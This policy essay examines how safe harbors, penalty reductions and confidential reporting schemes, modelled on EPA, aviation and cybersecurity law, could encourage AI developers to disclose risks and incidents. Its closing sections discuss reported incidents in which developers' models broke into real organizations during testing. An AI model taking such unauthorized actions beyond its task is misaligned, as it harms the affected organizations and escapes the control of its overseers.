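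In that early version of the study, both benefits appeared only among facilities with clean records, whereas Stafford had found the largest reward among those with poor records. The studies covered different laws and periods, so both results could be right. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that regulators had shifted their attention away from companies that reported and that those companies later complied better, which suggests that the companies deserved the reduced scrutiny.

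EPA officials disagreed about what it meant when a company reported itself. A former agency lawyer told Toffel and Short that the EPA tended to treat a self-report as a "red flag". One inspector said she would be less suspicious of such a company, and another said he would be more suspicious, because a company that makes one mistake probably makes others. The average result was favorable to companies that reported, but a company deciding whether to report couldn't know how its inspector would react.

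Most of what companies reported was trivial, which seriously qualifies the good news for those that report. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico examined every case in the Audit Policy's docket from 1994 to 1999 in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004). According to Stafford, more than 90 percent of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or recordkeeping. Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations with 551 that regulators had caught. The disclosed violations were likewise more often reporting failures than serious emissions or permit violations.

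Regulators may therefore have rewarded companies for admitting to late paperwork, but the studies provide much less evidence about what would happen to a company that admitted to a dangerous leak. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggested another possible explanation, that companies were using minor reports to distract officials from bigger problems. In *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008), a theoretical paper, lenient treatment leads companies to audit and report more, but some may do so instead of complying with other rules.

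Self-reporting was also very rare. In 2001 only about 5 in 10,000 hazardous waste facilities reported a violation, while inspectors found violations at about 100 in 10,000. Even a large reduction in inspections seems to have persuaded few companies to report, perhaps because most expected no inspection anyway.

AI developers can expect less from a similar reward. The EPA can offer fewer visits because its inspectors regularly visit facilities. No American agency routinely inspects AI models, and an agency that promised to leave a developer alone couldn't promise that state attorneys general or injured users would do the same.

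### Signs of legal caution at AI developers

The theory predicts that developers will sometimes cut, delay or reword a disclosure because it could expose them to penalties in court. This is hard to prove because lawyers' comments on a draft system card are normally privileged, and outsiders see only the published version.

The clearest example concerns training data rather than dangerous behavior. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model named the model's training data sources, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. That July, authors quoted the paper when they sued Meta for copyright infringement in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Less than two weeks later, Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The lawsuit probably came too late to cause the change, though Meta may have expected to be sued.

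Internal emails that later became public in the case are more direct. In one, a Meta manager discussed training on LibGen, an online library of pirated books, and proposed ways to reduce the legal risk, including not disclosing that Meta had used it. This is good evidence that a developer considered legal exposure when deciding what to tell the public, although Meta's use of LibGen became public anyway. Copyright differs from safety, however, because a developer that admits to using pirated books may be admitting to the violation itself, whereas one that reports a 5 percent failure rate is admitting only that its model is imperfect.

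Google and Meta have both weighed legal risk when deciding what to reveal, Google when it kept quiet about the Google+ flaw and Meta when its lawyers advised researchers studying teenagers. Neither case involved AI models, but at least one of the companies probably does the same for AI.

Delays and missing documents are weaker evidence of legal caution because haste could explain them just as well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. Both companies were racing to release products.

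Lawyers such as Pao and colleagues openly advise developers on how to word disclosures. Following their advice might make a disclosure more accurate, so cautious rewording doesn't always hurt readers, but it does when a lawyer replaces a number with an adjective.

There is also evidence that developers sometimes disclose risks despite legal trouble. OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress two months after the Raines sued, and Anthropic disclosed the Georgia paywall incident less than two weeks after receiving the FTC's demand for documents. Both companies may have withheld other information, and Anthropic had a separate reason to disclose because it was about to sell shares. But both could easily have postponed these disclosures, which suggests that fear of enforcement was not their main concern.

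## Safe harbors and other protections for disclosure

Lawmakers can encourage developers to keep disclosing risks by offering them legal protection. A safe harbor removes or reduces liability for a company that meets stated conditions. Securities law, for example, has one for companies that attach specific warnings to their forecasts. American officials have offered similar protections to polluters and pilots for decades, and legislators have proposed several for AI since 2025.

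Safe harbors and similar arrangements differ in what a company must disclose and to whom, what protection it gets in return, which cases the protection excludes, and who checks that the company met the conditions.

| Design | What to disclose, and to whom | Protection | Main limits | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal bill) | Model card and instructions, to the public; known failures, to professional users | Immunity from suits over errors in professional work | Recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud | Courts, after an injury |
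| SB 3444 (Illinois bill) | Safety protocol and test summary, to the public | Immunity for catastrophic harm | Intent and recklessness | No designated body |
| SB 813 (California, first draft) | Risks and incidents, to a private certifier | A defense against injury and property claims | Intentional misconduct | The certifier |
| Environmental audit policy | Violations, to the EPA | 75 or 100 percent off part of the fine | Serious harm, repeat violations | The EPA |
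| Justice Department policy | Crimes, to prosecutors | No prosecution, or a smaller fine | Aggravating circumstances | Prosecutors |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Unsafe events, to NASA | Regulators can't use the report | Accidents and crimes | NASA and the aviation regulator |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Technical details of threats, to the government or other companies | Limits on lawsuits and on regulators' use | Information outside the law's definitions | Courts |
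| SB 53 incident reports | Critical safety incidents, to a California agency | Exemption from public records requests | Officials can still use the report | State officials |

### Immunity in exchange for publishing

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. VentureBeat (2025) described it as the first stand-alone bill to combine a liability shield for AI developers with a transparency requirement. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would bar lawsuits against a developer over errors its product made while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client.

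In return, the developer would publish two documents before release. A model card would describe the training data sources, tests, limitations and safeguards. A model specification would include the hidden system prompt, any guiding document used in training, and the instructions for people who rate the model's answers. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it would have to justify each redaction in writing.

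The developer would also have 30 days to update these documents after discovering an important new way its product can fail. Suppose it learns on March 1 that its model miscalculates drug doses for children. It would keep its immunity if a child were hurt on March 20, but lose it if a child were hurt on April 10 because it still hadn't updated the documents.

According to the Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), professionals would keep their legal duty to verify an AI system's output. This division of labor is sensible because a doctor, unlike the developer, can examine the patient. But a doctor who reasonably relied on a model card that seemed sound may not have been negligent, which might leave an injured patient with nobody to sue.

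The bill has two other weaknesses. The 30 days start when the developer discovers the failure, so a developer that stopped testing after release would have nothing to update. The model card also has to be only as rigorous as those of industry peers, so the standard would fall if the whole industry published less.

PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed the bill at the committee stage in mid-2026, months after its planned start date of December 1, 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

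The Illinois General Assembly considered a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would be immune if it had published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a summary of its test results. It would still be liable for harm it caused intentionally or recklessly.

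Those conditions were easy to meet. The developer would write its own protocol, and the bill assigned no agency to check the reports. A developer could skip both documents for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference in risk from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or letting a US agency test its models. Either option would have involved more outside scrutiny.

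*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", while OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm and still let people and businesses use the technology. Two law professors who spoke to Munis agreed with Anthropic on the substance. Anat Lior said companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a weak requirement.

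OpenAI backed away in May, saying in written testimony that it did not support the liability provision and had earlier been silent on it (report reproduced in Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and returned it to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which both companies had endorsed. The governor signed it on July 6 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

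California's SB 813 became law without the immunity it originally offered AI developers. In the first draft, private organizations designated by the attorney general would have certified AI models. Certification would have given developers a defense against claims for injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) notes that Fathom, the group sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

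Business groups and consumer lawyers both opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the standards were vague and that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies, while the Consumer Attorneys of California objected to the immunity. In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with evidence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a later rewrite dropped the presumption too.

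Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. It creates a voluntary system of expert auditors, which the state must set up by January 1, 2028. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Either side could therefore cite an audit as evidence of whether the developer took care.

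### Would disclosure replace care?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared that certified developers would do the minimum and stop looking for new dangers. In its example, a company notices serious problems with certified driving software but uses it on the road anyway, and a car kills a pedestrian. Under the first draft, the family couldn't have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The committee also thought companies would avoid examining certified products closely, because knowing about a danger could make the resulting harm look intentional. Certifiers competing for customers might also lower their standards.

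Simple arithmetic supports the committee's main worry. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent harm that costs victims $50 million on average. A developer that has to pay for the harm will buy the safeguard, but one that is immune as long as it publishes its test results can save $10 million by going without, unless its customers or the government object.

The academics and AI experts who supported SB 813 argued that independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency. That is a good reason to have certifiers, but it doesn't justify giving immunity to the companies they certify. As the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out, courts can already consider whether a company followed industry standards when deciding whether it was careful.

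The RISE Act and SB 3444 might also fail to protect the disclosures that developers most fear making. Both exclude recklessness from their immunity, and recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. If a developer published a grave test result and released the model anyway, a plaintiff could cite that result as evidence of recklessness, so the immunity would be most secure for developers whose published results were reassuring.

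### Smaller penalties for companies that come forward

The EPA's Audit Policy avoids much of this problem because it reduces penalties without removing responsibility. An environmental fine usually has one part based on how serious the violation was and another that takes back what the company saved by breaking the law. If a company meets nine conditions, the EPA waives the first part but can still collect the second. It waives 75 percent of the first part if the company meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program.

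For example, a company that saved $30,000 by skipping a repair might face a penalty of that amount plus $100,000 for the seriousness of the violation. It would pay $130,000 if inspectors caught it, $55,000 if it qualified for the 75 percent reduction in the $100,000 portion, and $30,000 if it met all nine conditions. In each case it would pay at least the $30,000 it saved, so it wouldn't profit from breaking the law and then disclosing the violation.

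The conditions require a company to act quickly and on its own initiative. According to the law firm Goldberg Segalla, the company must discover the violation before the agency would have found it and disclose it within 21 days. The company must also fix the problem, prevent it from happening again and cooperate. Violations found through legally required monitoring don't qualify, nor do repeat violations or those that cause serious actual harm.

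Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and fewer than a dozen times did the EPA refuse to reduce penalties because of serious harm or imminent danger, according to EHS Daily Advisor. The agency may have applied this exclusion sparingly. Companies may also have rarely reported anything so serious, which would fit the finding that most disclosures concerned paperwork.

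The EPA doesn't promise to keep companies' disclosures secret. When the agency was preparing to open its online reporting system, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that the EPA expected to release unresolved disclosures in response to public records requests. The public can therefore learn about violations even when companies receive lower fines. This is a disadvantage for companies because people who sue them can read the disclosures too.

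The US Justice Department offers a similar bargain in its first department-wide corporate enforcement policy for criminal cases, released in March 2026. A company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly can avoid prosecution, a fine and an outside monitor, as Davis Polk (2026) explains. It still has to give up its illegal profits and compensate victims. Prosecutors can refuse this treatment if the misconduct was pervasive or especially egregious.

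Some companies come close but don't qualify, for example because they reported in good faith after prosecutors already knew about the misconduct. Under the new policy, these "near miss" companies get between 50 and 75 percent off the low end of the fine range in federal sentencing guidelines, whereas the 2025 policy gave them 75 percent (Crowell & Moring, 2026). A company that cooperated but never reported itself can get at most 50 percent off.

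These discounts are large compared with the one-third reduction that would persuade the developer in the last section's invented example to publish. However, each discount applies only to penalties from the agency that offers it.

### Reports that officials can't use as evidence

Aviation regulators took a different approach after a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. In 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly avoided a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport after misunderstanding their approach instructions. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't get the warning. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

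The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details before adding them to a public database. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have since submitted about two million reports.

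FAA regulations forbid the agency from using reports made to NASA in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their license if they reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the person in violation in another enforcement action during the previous five years.

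The FAA also has a program for airlines that resembles Anthropic's search of its transcripts. Airlines routinely analyze flight data to find unsafe patterns, such as approaches that are too fast. If the FAA has approved an airline's program, the agency won't use that data against the airline or its employees unless the data reveals a crime or a deliberate act. An airline that searches more of its data therefore doesn't give the FAA more evidence for fining it. A similar rule would help AI developers that search millions of transcripts for incidents their competitors may never look for.

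These rules bind the regulator more than the courts. After a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal judge recognized a limited privilege for reports that pilots had made under an airline's safety program, but another federal judge refused to recognize one after a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky. An airline that shares a report with the FAA therefore can't be sure that a court will keep it from injured passengers' lawyers.

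The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details such as a software flaw or an attacker's method. A company that follows the law's rules, which include removing unrelated personal information, can't be sued for sharing indicators. If it gives them to the federal government, federal and state agencies can't use them to bring an enforcement action over the company's lawful activities, but they can use them when writing cybersecurity rules.

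The law expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it that November. In early 2026, Congress extended it through September 30, 2026. It protects information that companies share after that date only if Congress has renewed it again.

### Confidential reports under state AI laws

California's SB 53 gives developers confidentiality but no immunity. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Those reports are exempt from California's public records law, as are summaries of risk from companies' internal use of their models. New York will also keep such summaries confidential. The California office can pass incident reports to other state agencies or the federal government, and nothing in the law stops the attorney general from using one to seek a fine. Litigants may still be able to obtain the developer's own copy through discovery,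 as they can with product safety reports.

Under New York's RAISE Act, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. In Illinois, developers will send incident reports to both the attorney general and the emergency management agency, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Greenberg Traurig explains that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. A developer there must therefore report incidents to the office that could fine it, though that office can also fine it for not reporting. Injured people can't sue under the Illinois act, but they can still bring ordinary injury claims.

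Confidentiality mainly keeps reports from customers, journalists and competitors. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents. The summaries could show a general increase in incidents, but they won't help a hospital decide which developer to trust or let outside researchers compare how officials treated different companies.

Competitors may lose the most when a developer reports only to a state agency. Anthropic began searching its test records only after OpenAI publicly disclosed what happened with Hugging Face. If OpenAI had told only a state agency, Anthropic might have waited months for an anonymous summary. NASA reduces this problem by publishing individual reports and sending alerts about urgent hazards. State AI agencies could do the same, but they would have more trouble keeping developers anonymous because so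 few companies build the most advanced models.

### Protecting people who test other companies' models

A law that protects developers who publish their own results does not protect an outside researcher who finds a flaw in a developer's model. The developer might still close the researcher's account for breaking its terms of use, or sue the researcher for unauthorized access to its systems.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments for AI developers. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws responsibly. They would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, perhaps with universities or other independent bodies deciding who qualifies. Researchers would depend on each company to keep its promises.

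Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it's unclear how far it covers tests for problems such as bias or dangerous advice. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It concluded that the law didn't cause most of the obstacles researchers described, such as account suspensions.

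Auditors need protection too, because they see confidential information and may reach conclusions that a developer dislikes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend safe harbors for good-faith researchers and auditors, provided the auditors follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a "liability gap" in which nobody is responsible for harm. A safe harbor shouldn't protect an auditor that carelessly approved a dangerous model.

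Protecting outsiders could also make developers more willing to disclose, because it makes flaws harder to keep secret. It also doesn't take away any rights from injured people.

### Reporting a testing incident

None of the AI bills would have given much protection to a developer deciding whether to report that its model had broken into real organizations during a test. The RISE Act would not have applied, because no professional was using the model to serve a client. SB 3444 would not have applied, because the damage was far below $1 billion. SB 813's auditing standards don't exist yet. SB 53 would have kept a required report confidential, but none of the incidents clearly met its definition of a critical safety incident.

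The Justice Department's policy was already in force, but it would have helped the developers little. It protects companies from criminal charges, and prosecutors would have struggled to prove that anyone intended the break-ins. The policy didn't restrain the FTC, the states or the European Commission, the authorities that pursued the developers.

The cybersecurity law was also in force when Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed the Irregular incidents. It could have protected technical details they shared with the government about the flaws their models had exploited. But the protection covers only the information a company shares, so a victim could still have sued over the break-in itself, and the FTC could have demanded the same facts directly from the developer. A public blog post about the incident would have had much weaker protection against regulators than a report sent through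 the government's own channel.

A policy like the EPA's would have helped some developers more than others. Anthropic told the public six days after its search turned up the first three incidents, so it would have easily met the 21-day deadline if it also told the regulator in that time. OpenAI would not have qualified for its handling of the Australian Medicare breach, because it waited a month to tell the government. Its Hugging Face report might not have qualified either if officials decided that the victim had discovered the attack independently. The policy would therefore have favored the kind of disclosure that officials say they want.

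Such a policy would need to account for the White House's October reporting mandate. The EPA gives no credit for violations found through legally required monitoring. According to JD Supra's *Department of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the Justice Department's definition of voluntary disclosure excludes misconduct that a company already had to report to the department. If agencies applied similar rules to AI, the mandate could remove the reward for reporting. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving credit for searching for problems, which the mandate doesn't require, and by penalizing companies that fail to report.

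An aviation-style system would have offered the strongest protection from regulators. The testing incidents caused no known deaths or injuries, so they resemble near misses more than accidents. The FTC would have needed evidence from another source, such as the organizations whose systems the models had entered. Other developers could have learned about the testing flaw quickly, but the public might never have learned which companies were involved. The system would also have needed aviation's exception for deliberate acts, so that it didn't protect a developer that knowingly left its test machines connected to the internet.

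Congress hasn't offered developers any of these protections. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major federal proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Their main provisions don't include protection for a company that reports its own incident.

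The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would increase the legal risk of an incident like those in Irregular's tests. But it would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would have a much smaller chance of keeping a break-in quiet.
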